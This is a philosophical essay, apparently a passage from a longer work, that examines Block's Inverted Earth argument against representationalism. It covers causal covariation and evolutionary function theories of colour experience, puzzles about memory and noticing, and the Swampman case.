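The other rule gives less weight to older experience. An encounter *s* years ago counts for e^(−*s*/2), which is a discount with a time constant of two years. After *t* years on Inverted Earth, the two colours have these weights:

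- yellow: 2(1 − e^(−*t*/2))
- blue: 2(e^(−*t*/2) − e^(−(*t*+15)/2))

They are equal when *t* is about 1.4, so the content changes when she is about sixteen and a half. For someone kidnapped at forty, the change comes at eighty under the majority rule, but still about 1.4 years after the move under the discounting rule.

Tye's formula gives no reason to prefer either rule, but this does not refute the claim that content shifts. Words change their meanings even though there is no particular day on which they change. Under both rules, the fifteen-year-old's experiences represent yellow after fifty years, when yellow has caused them for 77 per cent of her life. Block can choose a period long enough to satisfy any rule under which the present environment eventually determines content.

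The choice of rule matters more for a representationalist who accepts the shift. At twenty, the traveller's experience of the sky represents yellow on one rule and blue on the other. If phenomenal character is a kind of content, the two rules also imply different answers about what it is like for her to look at the sky. There ought to be a fact about what it is like, and it is hard to believe that this fact depends on a time constant that no observation of her or her surroundings could reveal.

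The change may also be gradual. Jane Heal, and later Macpherson independently, pointed out that the traveller still remembers Earth, so samples of blue might still help determine what she thinks when she uses the word "blue". If the contents of experience mixed in the same way, they would for a time be partly blue and partly yellow, and a representationalist would have to say how the sky looked then. A theorist could instead propose that experience changes abruptly at some threshold, but would then need to explain why the traveller doesn't notice.

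### What the surroundings contribute

Tracking representationalists claim that the world helps to make colour experience what it is, but they do not mean that a yellow thing has to be present whenever something looks yellow. *What Constitutes Phenomenal Character?* (Aydede 2025) illustrates this with an example. Sam looks at a round blue ball for five seconds. God then removes the ball but keeps her brain going in the same way, so that she hallucinates one. At further five-second intervals, God puts an exactly similar ball in its place, removes that one too, and returns the original. Sam notices no change during the twenty-five seconds.

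Dretske and Tye accept that Sam's experience has the same phenomenal character throughout. Since no ball is there for ten of the seconds, the blueness of either ball cannot be part of what makes it the kind of experience it is. The balls only cause the experience. Dretske and Tye hold that the experience has its character because it represents blueness, a property that many things can share, and that Sam's brain state represents this property because of its connections with blue things at other times. On this view, the yellow sky in front of the traveller at a given moment does not settle how it looks to her. The long-standing link between her Z-oscillations and yellow things would settle that, even if she were hallucinating.

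Tye later identified the phenomenal character of an experience of red with the colour red itself. In *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), he concluded that phenomenal character is "out there in the world". His argument starts from Harman's observation that people who introspect notice only the qualities their experiences represent external things as having. Tye adds that they are aware of phenomenal character, so it must be among those external qualities.

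Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, asks what it could mean to say that the character of seeing red is simply redness. A red pen would then have that character, and there might seem to be something it is like to be a pen. Tye answers that an experience has its character by representing it, much as the word "red" stands for redness without having to be printed in red. Speaks accepts that this answer avoids implying that pens are conscious, but he thinks it also removes what was new in Tye's view. Tye and other representationalists now agree that experiences represent redness without being red, and that what it is like for a person depends on which qualities her experiences represent. They disagree only about whether to call the quality represented "phenomenal character" or to use that name for the property of representing it.

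Tye stood by his position in his response, *Yes, Phenomenal Character Really Is Out There in the World*, but Speaks's diagnosis seems right, at least for Inverted Earth. Both formulations imply that what it is like for the traveller to see the sky changes if her experience comes to represent yellow and stays the same if it goes on representing blue. Tye's wording gives no additional reason to think that her surroundings could cause that change.

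### Aydede's case against represented colours

Aydede argues that the represented property does no more to constitute phenomenal character than the particular balls do. On tracking theories, a state represents blueness because past states of that type were causally related to blue things. He finds it mysterious how those past relations could make blueness itself part of a present experience.

This argument is not decisive by itself, because causal history can help determine what kind of thing something is. Two patches of inflamed skin may be exactly alike even though only one is sunburn, because the sun caused only one of them. But the sunburn need not feel any different from the other patch. An externalist has to show that phenomenal character, unlike the feel of a burn, can depend on causal history.

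Aydede's other argument uses differences among people with normal colour vision. In a study he cites, such people were asked to pick the chip that looked pure blue, with no trace of red or green. Their choices covered about seven neighbouring chips in a circle of forty. Aydede imagines three people looking at one of these chips:

| Person | Brain state | Content of the experience | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
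| Sam | her own type | pure blue (accurate) | "pure blue" |
| Kim | differs from Sam's | purplish blue (inaccurate) | "slightly purplish blue" |
| Eve | same type as Kim's | pure blue (accurate) | "slightly purplish blue", Aydede expects |

Eve's brain works like Kim's, but her ancestors evolved separately, and in her lineage this brain state acquired the function of indicating pure blue. Sam and Eve therefore represent the chip as having the same colour, and representationalism implies that it looks the same to them. Aydede thinks Eve's report is overwhelming evidence that it looks different to them.

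A determined externalist will reply that Eve's words are poor evidence, since a brain state like Kim's would produce them whatever it represented. But Eve is judging whether the chip in front of her has any red in it, which does not require her to remember how things looked on another planet. If Sam's experience is exactly like hers, their disagreement needs explaining. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert have suggested that a chip can be both pure blue and purplish blue, so that Sam and Eve each see one of its colours correctly. Aydede counters that objects would then have many colours that most normal observers cannot see, and that tracking theories do not explain why each person's visual system picks out the one it does.

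He concludes that the type of brain state determines which character an experience has, even if it must also represent something to have any character at all. He argues in detail against Dretske's theory and extends the argument to Tye's without working through the differences. The extension would need a version of Eve whose brain state got its content from her present surroundings rather than her ancestry. He would then have to address which surroundings and which lenses count as normal, a question to which Tye himself has given two answers.

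## Whether the traveller could fail to notice that colours look different

Block's argument requires that the content of the traveller's experience shift, and one reading of the causal covariation theory implies that it does. If so, a representationalist who holds that theory must say that the way colours look to her shifts too. After fifty years, Inverted Earth's yellow sky would look to her the way bananas looked on Earth. Block argues that it would still look the way Earth's sky did. The traveller never reports a change, so the two sides disagree about what her reports can establish.

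### Block's argument from noticing

If colours came to look inverted to the traveller, almost everything she sees would look different. The change would also be large, because red and green, or blue and yellow, are about as different as two colours can look. People notice changes of that size in their own experience. The traveller notices nothing, so Block concludes that her experience has not changed.

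In *Qualia*, he supports this by pointing out that she notices no difference when she wakes up in her counterpart's bed. But a causal covariation theorist can agree that nothing looks different that first morning, because the content of her experience has not yet shifted. The argument also has to cover the decades that follow, and Robert Stalnaker's version, which Bartlett reports, does. If someone told the traveller late in life that she had been moved to Inverted Earth, she could not say when it had happened.

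William Lycan accused Block of assuming phenomenal internalism, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. The comparison between molecule-for-molecule twins rests on that assumption, but the argument from noticing does not, because its main premise is about which changes people can detect in their own experience, whatever those changes depend on. Lycan conceded this later in the same book. If the argument succeeds, it supports internalism, because what the traveller's experience is like stays the same while its content and her surroundings change.

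The premise treats experience differently from thought. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth, he would not notice his "water" thoughts coming to be about XYZ, but few philosophers would conclude that those thoughts had stayed the same. Yet when the traveller notices no change in experience, most readers conclude that there was none. Even Burge, whose arthritis case helped to establish externalism about thought, wrote in 2003 that representationalism had long seemed to him "to resist belief". Externalists about experience therefore need to explain how the traveller could fail to notice so large a change.

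### A change too slow to notice

Lycan suggested that the look of colours might change along with content, but too slowly for the traveller to detect. For example, complementary colours are twenty steps apart on a circle of forty colour samples. If the inversion took fifty years, each colour would move one step every two and a half years, and nobody could detect the change from one day to the next.

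Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people miss slow changes. Macpherson cites work by Simons, Franconeri and Reimer from 2000, in which people often failed to notice an object gradually changing colour. But she says she knew of no study in which everything in a scene gradually changed colour, and that it is hard to imagine people missing such a change. It is not so hard to imagine, though, if the colours change by one step every two and a half years.

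Block's own answer relies on memory. Someone who misses a slow change on a screen can still see the difference when the first and last images are side by side. The traveller can make a similar comparison by recalling how things looked when she was young. If grass has come to look red to her, she should remember that it used to look green. Block sees no reason to distrust her long-term memory about this.

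### Memories that change with experience

Lycan and Michael Tye reply that her memories would change too. At sixty-five the traveller looks up and thinks, "It's the same blue I saw as a child." On their account, her experience by then represents the sky as yellow, her word "blue" means yellow, and her memory represents her childhood sky as yellow. The memory is false, but it matches her present experience, so she notices no difference.

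This is plausible for memories of facts. Tye compares remembering a fact to storing a sentence in an inner language, whose meaning, like that of a spoken sentence, can change with the surroundings. But the traveller may be comparing the sky with a mental picture. Tye treats such a picture as an array of cells filled with symbols for colours and other features. If the symbols come to stand for different colours, the picture represents different colours, and according to representationalism, what it is like to have the picture changes too.

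In her thesis, Macpherson finds this hard to reconcile with Tye's claim that people who introspect are aware only of what their experiences represent. If the traveller was aware only of blueness when she looked at Earth's sky, one might expect her to remember blueness. Tye has to say that she stored a symbol she was never aware of. This is consistent, since people need not be aware of how their memories work, but he still needs a reason to think that the pictures in her memory change what they represent.

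Block complained that Lycan and Tye were defending externalism about the character of experience by assuming externalism about the character of memories, which he said "seems a bit pathetic". They replied that he begged the question himself if he assumed the opposite. Bartlett thinks each side has a point, depending on which one is trying to prove something. Lycan and Tye may fairly point out that Block has not shown the traveller's memories to be reliable. But to prove that her experience has changed, they cannot assume that her memories have changed in the same way.

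Lycan said that he relied only on the claim that the *content* of memories depends on surroundings, which Block accepts. Bartlett answers that this is irrelevant unless the phenomenal character of memories changes too, because the traveller is comparing how things look. Bernard Molyneux suggested to Bartlett how the change in content could matter. Stored memories are not conscious, so perhaps the mind cannot store an experience as an experience and has to store a description of it. The description's meaning would then change along with the traveller's other thoughts. Bartlett doubts that these are the only two options.

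### Reconstructed images

Tye also appealed to psychological experiments suggesting that recalling an image is more like making a new sketch than taking out an old photograph, and that people's concepts guide the sketch. The traveller might therefore use her present colour concepts to reconstruct Earth's sky, and get its colour wrong.

The experiments give a reason to doubt that her memories are a perfect record, but not to expect this particular error. Her brain works just as it would have if she had stayed on Earth without lenses, so it would reconstruct her memory of Earth's sky in the same way in either place. Nobody would expect that process to turn a blue sky yellow on Earth. To say that it does so on Inverted Earth, Tye has to assume that the resulting image differs in character because the surroundings differ, and the psychology of memory does not support that assumption.

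### Bartlett on the burden of proof

Bartlett's main objection applies to all three replies. Causal covariation theorists need Inverted Earth to support their view as Twin Earth supported externalism about thought, so it is not enough to rebut a counterexample, as Lycan and Tye try to do. Putnam would have persuaded few readers if he had said only that nobody had proved that Oscar and his double meant the same thing. Causal covariation theorists likewise need a positive reason to believe that the sky comes to look different to the traveller.

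None of the three replies gives a reason to think that colours would come to look inverted to the traveller. At best, they show that she would not notice if this happened, which removes one reason for thinking that it would not happen.

Bartlett argues that two of the replies, which appeal to slow change and reconstructed memory, show only that the traveller *might* not notice. He thinks the theorist has to show that no traveller *could* notice.

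Before Kay leaves Earth, surgeons upgrade her visual system so that she can detect even a very slow change in how colours look. Suppose that colours come to look inverted to her, and she says that tomatoes are a different colour from how they used to look. Something in her body must have caused this remark, because surroundings can affect what people say only by affecting their bodies. She would not have made it if she had stayed on Earth, so the move must have changed her internally. A phenomenal internalist can then say that this internal change altered how tomatoes look to her. Ordinary travellers may undergo the same inversion without noticing it. If so, the same event caused it in them, and it should have the same explanation. If only Kay undergoes it, the internalist can explain it by her upgrade. Either way, her experience is no evidence that surroundings can change phenomenal character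 by themselves. The same goes for a traveller whom surgeons have given a photographic memory, so that she recalls Earth's colours without reconstructing them.

A causal covariation theorist should reply that Kay could not notice the change, however good her visual system was, because the lenses cancel the difference between the planets and leave nothing new inside her for the upgraded system to detect. Bartlett anticipates this reply and objects that it assumes the change consists only in a new relation to the surroundings, when the point at issue is whether such a change is possible. The theorist can still offer the reply as an explanation without treating it as evidence. But then the speed of the change makes no difference, since Kay would miss it even if it took a second. Bartlett thinks theorists who appeal to slowness have already given up the idea that only the traveller's relation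 to her surroundings changes.

His argument depends on the parallel with Twin Earth, which *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* rejects on the grounds that the lenses are an obstacle to sight. If the cases do differ, representationalists need not expect them to be equally persuasive. But only those who deny that the content of the traveller's experience shifts can use the paper's reason for rejecting the parallel.

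### Deriving the verdict from a theory

An externalist might derive the changed-character verdict from the causal covariation theory, but Bartlett says that using the theory to support its own interpretation of the case gets things the wrong way round. That seems too strict as a general rule. Relativity implies that a twin who makes a fast journey through space will return younger than the one who stayed at home. Few people would have guessed this by imagining the journey, but physicists accept it because the theory has passed other tests. An externalist could likewise accept a surprising verdict about the traveller if the theory that implies it had enough independent support.

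The causal covariation theory has some independent support, but it shares that support with other versions of tracking representationalism. Harman's observations about Eloise and the tree are a reason to explain character by content, and tracking would give content a place in the physical world. Both points support Dretske's version equally well, and on his version evolution fixes what the traveller's experiences represent, so the sky still looks blue to her. To show that the character of her experiences has changed, an externalist needs an argument that her *present* surroundings fix what they represent. Without one, the theory's general support does not outweigh the evidence of her reports.

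Bartlett adds that if neither side had a good argument, internalism would be the reasonable default for anyone who is not a dualist. Both sides agree that changes in the body can change experience, but only externalists say that something more is involved. This is a modest consideration, since representationalists think the addition helps to explain consciousness.

### Sudden switches and the halfway problem

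Lycan and Tye did not want the change to be sudden. Bartlett cites an argument by David Chalmers against the idea that the way colours look could switch rapidly without the person noticing. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers imagined someone with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job as part of her brain, and a switch that puts one or the other in control. Suppose the circuit produces blue experiences where the brain tissue produces red ones. Each time someone flipped the switch, her experience would change from red to blue or back. But since the circuit does the same job as the tissue, she would still say and judge that nothing had changed, even while paying close attention. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded that the circuit and the tissue must produce the same experiences.

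He was arguing about what brains are made of, not where people live, but a representationalist who thinks the content of the traveller's experience changes abruptly faces a similar difficulty. The traveller might be watching the sky at the moment it stopped looking blue and began to look yellow, and she would still say it looked the same.

If the change is gradual, the theorist has to say what the sky looks like halfway through. Tye gave up the causal covariation theory because he could not answer this question. At the midpoint, the traveller's Z-oscillations have correlated with blue things in the past and yellow things more recently, and neither correlation outweighs the other. Macpherson suggests that they might then represent neither colour, both colours equally, or the property of being blue or yellow, but she finds no plausible phenomenal character for any of these options.

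The way the sky looks to the traveller might change from blue to yellow through an intermediate colour. If each colour moved round the colour circle, as in the arithmetic above, the sky would at some point look green or red to her. But her Z-oscillations have never been correlated with green or red things, so a causal covariation theorist has no reason to say that they represent either colour. If blue instead faded through grey, red and green would presumably do the same, and halfway through nothing would look coloured to her, even though her brain would still respond differently to tomatoes and grass and she would still sort them easily by colour.

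A similar result follows if her experience represents the sky as being blue or yellow. On Earth blue things caused Z-oscillations and yellow things caused W-oscillations, and on Inverted Earth it is the other way round. At the midpoint both states would therefore represent the same property, being blue or yellow. Representationalism then implies that they have the same phenomenal character, so the sky and a local banana, which is blue, would look the same colour to the traveller, but she would say they looked completely different.

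Lycan was not troubled by the problem. He might say that there is no precise fact about how the sky looks during the change, just as there may be none about what a word means while its meaning is changing. But a word's meaning can be unclear without affecting how a speaker feels, whereas the traveller seems to see a definite colour every time she looks up. Bartlett agrees that the problem is serious, but he thinks the debate need not address it because nobody has given good reason to think that the look of colours changes at all.

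### Two tomatoes at once

In another variation, the traveller compares two colours at the same time, so she does not have to rely on memory. This variation uses the principle that if two things differ in colour but a person cannot tell their colours apart by looking, her experiences of those colours are not dramatically different. If her experiences differed as much as seeing red differs from seeing green, she could tell the colours apart.

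Through her lenses, the ordinary traveller would see an Earth tomato as very different from a local one, so she could easily tell them apart. Showing her both would not be a problem for externalists. The variation therefore uses people with a second pair of eyes at the back of their heads, served by a separate visual system. Their visual field is like a split screen, with one half for each pair. Before a traveller of this species leaves home, surgeons put inverting lenses in her front eyes and seal her back eyes.

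Many years later, when the content of her experience has shifted, she looks at a green local tomato through her front eyes. A surgeon opens her back eyes and holds a red tomato from home behind her, of exactly the complementary shade. Her front-eye experience represents green, because green tomatoes have for years caused that type of experience in that system. Her back-eye experience represents red, because only red tomatoes have ever caused it in the other system. Representationalism then implies that the two tomatoes look as different to her as red and green things normally do. But she cannot tell their colours apart by looking, because the lenses make the green tomato affect her just as a red one would. Externalist representationalism therefore conflicts with the principle.

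The traveller would say that the tomatoes matched, and nothing has happened to her lenses or eyes that could undo the inversion. This counts against the reply an externalist might insist on, that the tomatoes look different to the traveller and she can therefore tell them apart.

A more promising reply is that the two visual systems may not really be separate. To compare the colours, the traveller has to bring information from both pairs of eyes together somewhere in her brain. A causal covariation theorist could say that the states at that later stage determine how colours look. Both tomatoes would produce the same type of state there, and after years on Inverted Earth that type of state would represent green. She would then see both tomatoes as green and be mistaken about the one from home, so there would be no conflict with the principle. The drawback is that her back eyes, which were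 surgically sealed and have never seen anything on Inverted Earth, would give her mistaken experiences as soon as they opened.

A second version of the argument targets theories on which evolution fixes content. A mutation inverts the colours seen by the front eyes and seals the back eyes. The traveller's descendants inherit it, and over generations their front-eye states acquire the function of indicating green, while their unused back-eye states keep the function of indicating red. If a surgeon opens a descendant's back eyes, these theories imply that the descendant too has experiences that represent different colours, although he cannot tell the two tomatoes apart. This version also assumes that the front-eye states could gain a new function without changing the function of the back-eye states.

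### What the traveller knows about her experience

The traveller can be right about her present experience even if the changed-character verdict is correct. Externalists about thought have a standard explanation of how people know what they think, which Macpherson summarises in her thesis. Oscar's belief about what he is thinking uses the same concept as the thought itself, so when one comes to be about XYZ, the other does too. An externalist can say the same about the traveller. After fifty years, when she says that the sky "looks blue", she means that it looks yellow, and according to the changed-character verdict it does. But if her beliefs shifted sooner or later than her experience, she would be wrong for a time.

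The traveller does not know how her present experience compares with her earlier ones. Tye accepts this. He thinks people have privileged access to their present states of mind, a direct and authoritative way of knowing about them, but not to their past ones. People often misremember how things looked, and a better memory would make such mistakes rarer. But on Tye's account, no improvement in the traveller's memory would help her discover her mistake.

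Macpherson argues that the problem also affects knowledge of present experience. Morag, the courier who travels between the planets every few days, could picture Earth's sky as she left and keep the picture in mind until she arrived on Inverted Earth. If each planet determines the content of her memories while she is there, the picture must change from blue to yellow at some point on the way. She would not notice the change, even though she was attending to the experience the whole time.

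Tye maintains that the character of a person's experience cannot change unnoticeably while she stays in one setting. Morag flies from one setting to another, so he could treat her case as an exception. Macpherson doubts that he can confine the problem to such cases. Following Sydney Shoemaker, she argues that knowing what one's experience is like requires the ability to recognise it and to tell it apart from others. If an experience could change completely while someone was attending to it and still seem the same to her, it is hard to see how she could have that ability.

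## Theories on which ancestral environments fix colour experience

The puzzles about memory and the halfway point arise because, on the causal covariation theory, moving to a new planet can change what an experience represents. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Fred Dretske argued instead that evolution fixes what a colour experience represents. Moving to another planet does not change a person's ancestors, so on this evolutionary function theory, the sky of Inverted Earth looks blue to the traveller for the rest of her life.

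### Systemic and acquired functions

Dretske begins with instruments such as thermometers and speedometers. In the definition that McIntyre quotes in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property. A thermometer has its function because people made it to measure temperature. Nobody made the eye, so Dretske derives its functions from natural selection. Suppose that Z-oscillations usually occurred in the traveller's distant ancestors when something blue was in view, and that this information helped them to survive and have children. Z-oscillations in their descendants then have the function of indicating blue.

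Functions help to explain how a state can misrepresent. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, describes why misrepresentation is a problem for theories that rely on correlation alone. An inner state that occurs when an animal sees a snake will sometimes also occur when the animal sees a coiled rope. If the state represented everything that caused it, it would represent "snake or rope" and could never be wrong. But if selection preserved the state because it helped the animal's ancestors avoid snakes, there is reason to say that it represents snakes and that the animal is mistaken about the rope.

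Dretske distinguishes two kinds of function. A state gets its systemic functions from evolution and its acquired functions from the individual's learning. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains the distinction with a speedometer. A speedometer with a blank dial carries precise information about speed, but the driver cannot use it until someone adds numbers. Experiences are like the needle's positions on the blank dial, and learning concepts is like adding the numbers. A child seeing a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult looking from the same place, but only the adult believes that it is a tree.

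Dretske holds that a state with a systemic function is an experience only if the creature could also learn to use it in forming beliefs. States in early visual processing probably register abrupt changes in brightness, for example, but as Skokowski notes, people cannot form beliefs based on them, and there is nothing it is like to have them.

On this theory, the traveller's lenses are like smaller wheels fitted to a car. Smaller wheels turn more often in each mile, so the speedometer needle moves too far round the dial. The needle will be just as wrong after fifty years, but the driver can paint new numbers on the dial and read the speed correctly. Similarly, the traveller's Z-oscillations keep their inherited function, so her experience misrepresents the yellow sky as blue however long she stays. Since Dretske identifies phenomenal character with what an experience represents, the character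 stays the same too. Her beliefs change, like the numbers on the dial, and she comes to believe, truly, that the sky is yellow. In the passage that Macpherson quotes, Dretske says that learning can change "what we see something as" but not what we see.

This result depends on his decision to tie experience to inherited functions alone. Dretske and David Papineau both accept that learning can work as a kind of selection within a lifetime, so training might also give a machine functions. If fifty years of successfully picking out yellow things could give Z-oscillations a new *sensory* function, the content of the traveller's experience would shift after all. Peters offers a reason to think it could not, which is that people learn that the red, round thing in front of them is a tomato but arguably do not learn to see it as red and round. This is plausible for someone kidnapped at fifteen, but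 less clear for the twin who received the lenses at birth, because a newborn's visual system may still need experience to develop.

### Tye's mixed theory

Tye (1998), in *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism*, combined evolution with causal covariation. On his theory, a state represents what it covaries with under normal conditions. If a creature has a design, which for animals means an evolutionary past, its normal conditions are the ones it was designed for. Otherwise, they are the conditions of the place where it has settled, provided it has functioned well there for long enough.

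The traveller's eyes evolved on Earth, without inverting lenses. Under those conditions her Z-oscillations would covary with blue things, so they represent blue wherever she lives. Tye also wrote in 1998 that experiences change their contents in a new setting, but this criterion seems to allow that only for a creature without a design. In his 2000 book he added that the lenses interfere with the natural state of her eyes.

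Dretske and Tye therefore agree about the traveller, but they use evolution differently. Suppose blue berries were the only blue things that affected her ancestors' survival. One could then argue on Dretske's theory that Z-oscillations have the function of indicating blue berries, or even food, and he would need a reason to say that they have the function of indicating blue instead. Tye has less difficulty here, because the oscillations would occur with anything blue, whether or not it was useful. The difference matters to the claim that the traveller is in error, because if X-oscillations had the function of indicating ripe fruit, her experience of a ripe green tomato on Inverted Earth would be accurate.

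### Seeing blue and believing yellow

On both theories, the traveller misperceives the colour of almost everything for the rest of her life. This does her no harm, since she still chooses ripe tomatoes and fetches whatever her neighbours ask for. Her success does not show that her experiences are accurate, just as someone can always be on time by allowing for a clock that is ten minutes fast.

The more serious difficulty is that her beliefs have changed while her experiences have not. People often disbelieve what they see, as when a skier in yellow goggles believes that the snow is white but can say that it looks yellow. The traveller, however, sees the sky as blue, believes that it is yellow and is unaware of any disagreement. Macpherson's charge, described earlier, that she is radically wrong about her own experience therefore applies here too.

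Dretske's account of introspection makes this charge hard for him to answer. He compares introspection to a surgeon learning about a patient's organs by looking at an ultrasound screen. On his account, people learn what their experiences are like by attending to the things they see and applying concepts to them. Skokowski explains that introspective knowledge is an acquired representation, because it uses learned concepts. If the traveller's concepts have adjusted to Inverted Earth, she will apply her concept of yellow to the sky and conclude that she is having an experience of yellow. On Dretske's theory, she is having an experience of blue.

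A representationalist might reply that the traveller has two sets of colour concepts, and that only the set she applies to objects has changed, not the set she applies to her experiences. Macpherson points out that Tye cannot give this reply, because he holds, rightly in her view, that people use the same concept of a shade of red when they look at a red thing and when they introspect.

Another reply is that the traveller's beliefs about colour do not change, because their contents were fixed either by her first linguistic community or by what usually caused those beliefs when she learned to speak. In response, Macpherson describes a child who receives the lenses and moves to Inverted Earth after her experiences have acquired their contents but before she has learned any words. The child learns to speak there, where yellow things cause the beliefs she expresses with "blue". Both versions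 of the reply therefore imply that she believes the sky looks yellow to her, but on Dretske's and Tye's theories it looks blue to her.

One might also define red as whatever causes the experiences people describe by saying "that looks red". Macpherson objects that representationalists would then be explaining experiences of red as those that represent red, and red as the cause of those same experiences. To avoid this circle, they have to treat colours as properties that objects have whether or not anyone sees them. *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* (Bain 2007) argues that such objectivism requires externalism about both colour experience and colour thought, and that externalists can overcome the problems Macpherson and others raise.

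Macpherson thinks this leaves representationalists who want to keep some externalism about belief with only the option mentioned earlier, on which colour beliefs take their content from experience. Such beliefs would then depend on the outside world only because experiences do. She calls this a "novel" externalism and notes the irony that philosophers accepted externalism for thoughts and only later extended it to perception.

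As Speaks replied, this option is consistent with Putnam's and Burge's externalism, which concerns only some thoughts. But Burge thought his argument would work for a colour adjective as well as for "arthritis", so a representationalist who accepts it for diseases needs a reason to reject it for colours. One reason might be that people usually form beliefs about colour just by looking. This explains why the traveller might still believe that the sky is blue. It explains less well why "blue" should keep its old meaning when she speaks to people who use the word for yellow. If the word's meaning changes but her belief does not, what she sincerely says is no longer what she believes.

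### Duplicates with different ancestors

Evolutionary theories support the same-character verdict for the traveller only because her ancestors lived on Earth. Suppose people also evolved independently on Inverted Earth, and their eyes naturally contain the same inverting material as her lenses. One of these people has lived a life matching hers, and after fifty years their bodies are exactly alike. When the two look at the yellow sky, both have Z-oscillations and say, "How blue!"

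His ancestors had Z-oscillations when they looked at yellow things, so Dretske's theory implies that the sky looks yellow to him and blue to her. Tye's mixed theory implies the same, since the two people's visual systems evolved for different conditions. They have the same brain state and are looking at the same sky from the same place, so on both theories the difference in what their experiences are like comes entirely from their ancestors.

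Block's argument from noticing does not apply to this pair, since the way colours look to each of them has not changed. Dretske therefore avoids the puzzles about memory, but he still has to deny phenomenal internalism, which he does openly. According to Skokowski, Dretske argues that people need a concept of red to be aware that something looks red to them. Putnam's Twin Earth reasoning shows that what concepts are about can depend on things outside the head, so Dretske concludes that the qualities of experience depend on outside things too.

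This does not follow, because Dretske himself accepts that someone without a concept of red can be aware of red. The quality of an experience therefore does not depend on having a concept. His argument may show that what people can *know* about their experiences depends partly on their history, but he needs another argument to show that the experiences themselves do.

### Ford on biological function

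Jason Ford (2011), in *Tye-dyed teleology and the inverted spectrum*, argues that biology cannot support Tye's distinction between correct and incorrect colour vision. He considers two people on Earth, one with normal and one with inverted colour vision, who behave identically. Tye says that only the normal person sees colours correctly, because only her visual system works as it evolved to work. Ford objects that no biologically acceptable notion of function distinguishes them. Natural selection favours traits for their effects on survival and reproduction, and without a difference in behaviour, neither kind of colour vision has an advantage.

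Tye could answer that functions depend on what actually happened, even if another arrangement would have worked equally well. Suppose red things caused X-oscillations in all the ancestors of both people. The oscillations then have the function of indicating red. The person with inverted vision inherited them with that function, but green things cause them in her, so she misperceives. Ford's objection is harder to answer if both kinds of vision have long existed in the population. Each then has its own history of success, and it seems arbitrary to call either one incorrect.

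For the same reason, the objection does not refute what Dretske and Tye say about the traveller. They need only the historical fact that blue things caused Z-oscillations on Earth, not the claim that her ancestors' colour vision was better than an inverted alternative.

The objection is more threatening when applied to her descendants. Suppose surgeons invert her colour vision genetically, so that her children inherit the inversion and need no lenses. Her family remains on Inverted Earth among people with ordinary eyes, in whom the yellow sky causes W-oscillations. Both groups behave alike and do equally well. At first, Z-oscillations in her family have the function of indicating blue, but yellow things then cause them for several generations. If all ancestors count equally, the family's long past on Earth may outweigh this for many thousands of years. If only recent selection counts, the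 function might change within a few generations.

No difference in behaviour between the groups could show which rule is right. Dating the change is therefore a problem for this theory, as it was for the covariation theory within a single lifetime. If the function changes at a definite generation, the sky will look yellow to a child whose mother saw it as blue, even if their brains do not differ in any relevant way.

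### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and that, by coincidence, an exact replica forms from the materials there. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. But Swampman has no ancestors, so selection has given his states no functions. On Dretske's theory, those states therefore represent nothing, and Swampman has no experiences. If he touched a hot stove, he would cry out and pull his hand away but feel no pain.

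Dretske accepts this conclusion and supports it by imagining a whirlwind that happens to assemble an exact copy of his car. The needle on its fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but nobody put it there to show how much fuel is left, so according to Dretske it does not represent the amount of fuel. This is plausible for a gauge, but it is much harder to believe that a person could lack experiences for the same reason.

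Macpherson thinks most philosophers would regard the conclusion as a reason to reject the theory, since it makes Swampman a philosophical zombie, a creature physically and behaviourally like a person but without consciousness. In her thesis she argues that Inverted Earth forces representationalists either to accept that zombies are possible or to deny that people have authoritative knowledge of their current experiences. Sydney Shoemaker adds that if zombies are possible, people cannot know that they are not zombies themselves, because a zombie would hold the same beliefs about its own experience. Macpherson is less persuaded by this, since people may know their experiences in a special way, by being acquainted with them.

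Defenders of evolutionary theories have several ways to resist the intuition that Swampman is conscious. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* attributes the intuition partly to the improbability of the case, in which Swampman can, by pure chance, breathe the local air and apparently speak the local language. Papineau argues that an imaginary creature is no more relevant to a theory of representation than an imaginary substance that behaves like water is to the chemistry of water. Ruth Millikan holds that scientific kinds group things that are alike for a good reason. On her view, Swampman does not belong to the same kind as human beings, because they share their abilities through a common history and he resembles them only by accident.

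*What really lives in the swamp* accepts Millikan's view of kinds but argues that Swampman can be an informative case even if he has no representations. Imagining a physics laboratory in a universe without conscious beings can help a student see that explanations in quantum mechanics do not depend on consciousness. Similarly, we can imagine Davidson without his evolutionary history and ask whether psychological explanations of his behaviour would work any less well. If they would work just as well, selection history is probably not what makes them succeed.

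Peters replaces Swampman with a real animal. At some point in the past, a mutation gave an animal a state that became the first conscious experience in its offspring. Selection had favoured the state by the time the offspring inherited it, so on an evolutionary theory their state represented something. The parent behaved the same way, but its state had no history of selection and so represented nothing. If consciousness requires representation, the offspring were conscious and the parent was not. Peters objects that consciousness would then make no difference to behaviour, although pain surely makes people pull their hands away from hot things.

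Part of his objection is that it would be unclear why consciousness evolved. Dretske's answer, as Skokowski reports it, is that selection favours states that carry useful information, and that consciousness results from this process but is not itself selected for. The other part of the objection is harder to answer. If being conscious is a matter of history, it cannot by itself explain why someone pulls a hand away from a stove. Similarly, a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery buy the same things, because a shopkeeper can respond only to the paper and ink.

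Tye's 1998 criterion allows Swampman to have experiences, because a creature without a design can acquire contents by functioning well where it has settled. But it seems to imply that Swampman becomes conscious only some time after he first appears, even if nothing relevant changes inside him. Peters describes a related problem. Suppose that the first animal in his story flees from a harmless, slithering creature. Fleeing wastes energy, so the state that causes it does not help the animal to function well and represents nothing. If the slithering creatures then catch a disease that is deadly to the animal, fleeing becomes useful and the state starts to represent them. The animal would become conscious because another species fell ill, although its own behaviour had not changed.

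Block also asked what happens if Swampman goes to Inverted Earth. The table shows how the sky there would look to four people according to each theory, as far as that theory's stated criteria settle it.

| Person looking at Inverted Earth's yellow sky | Dretske | Tye's 1998 criterion | Tye in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller | blue | blue | blue |
| A native whose inverting eyes evolved there | yellow | yellow | yellow |
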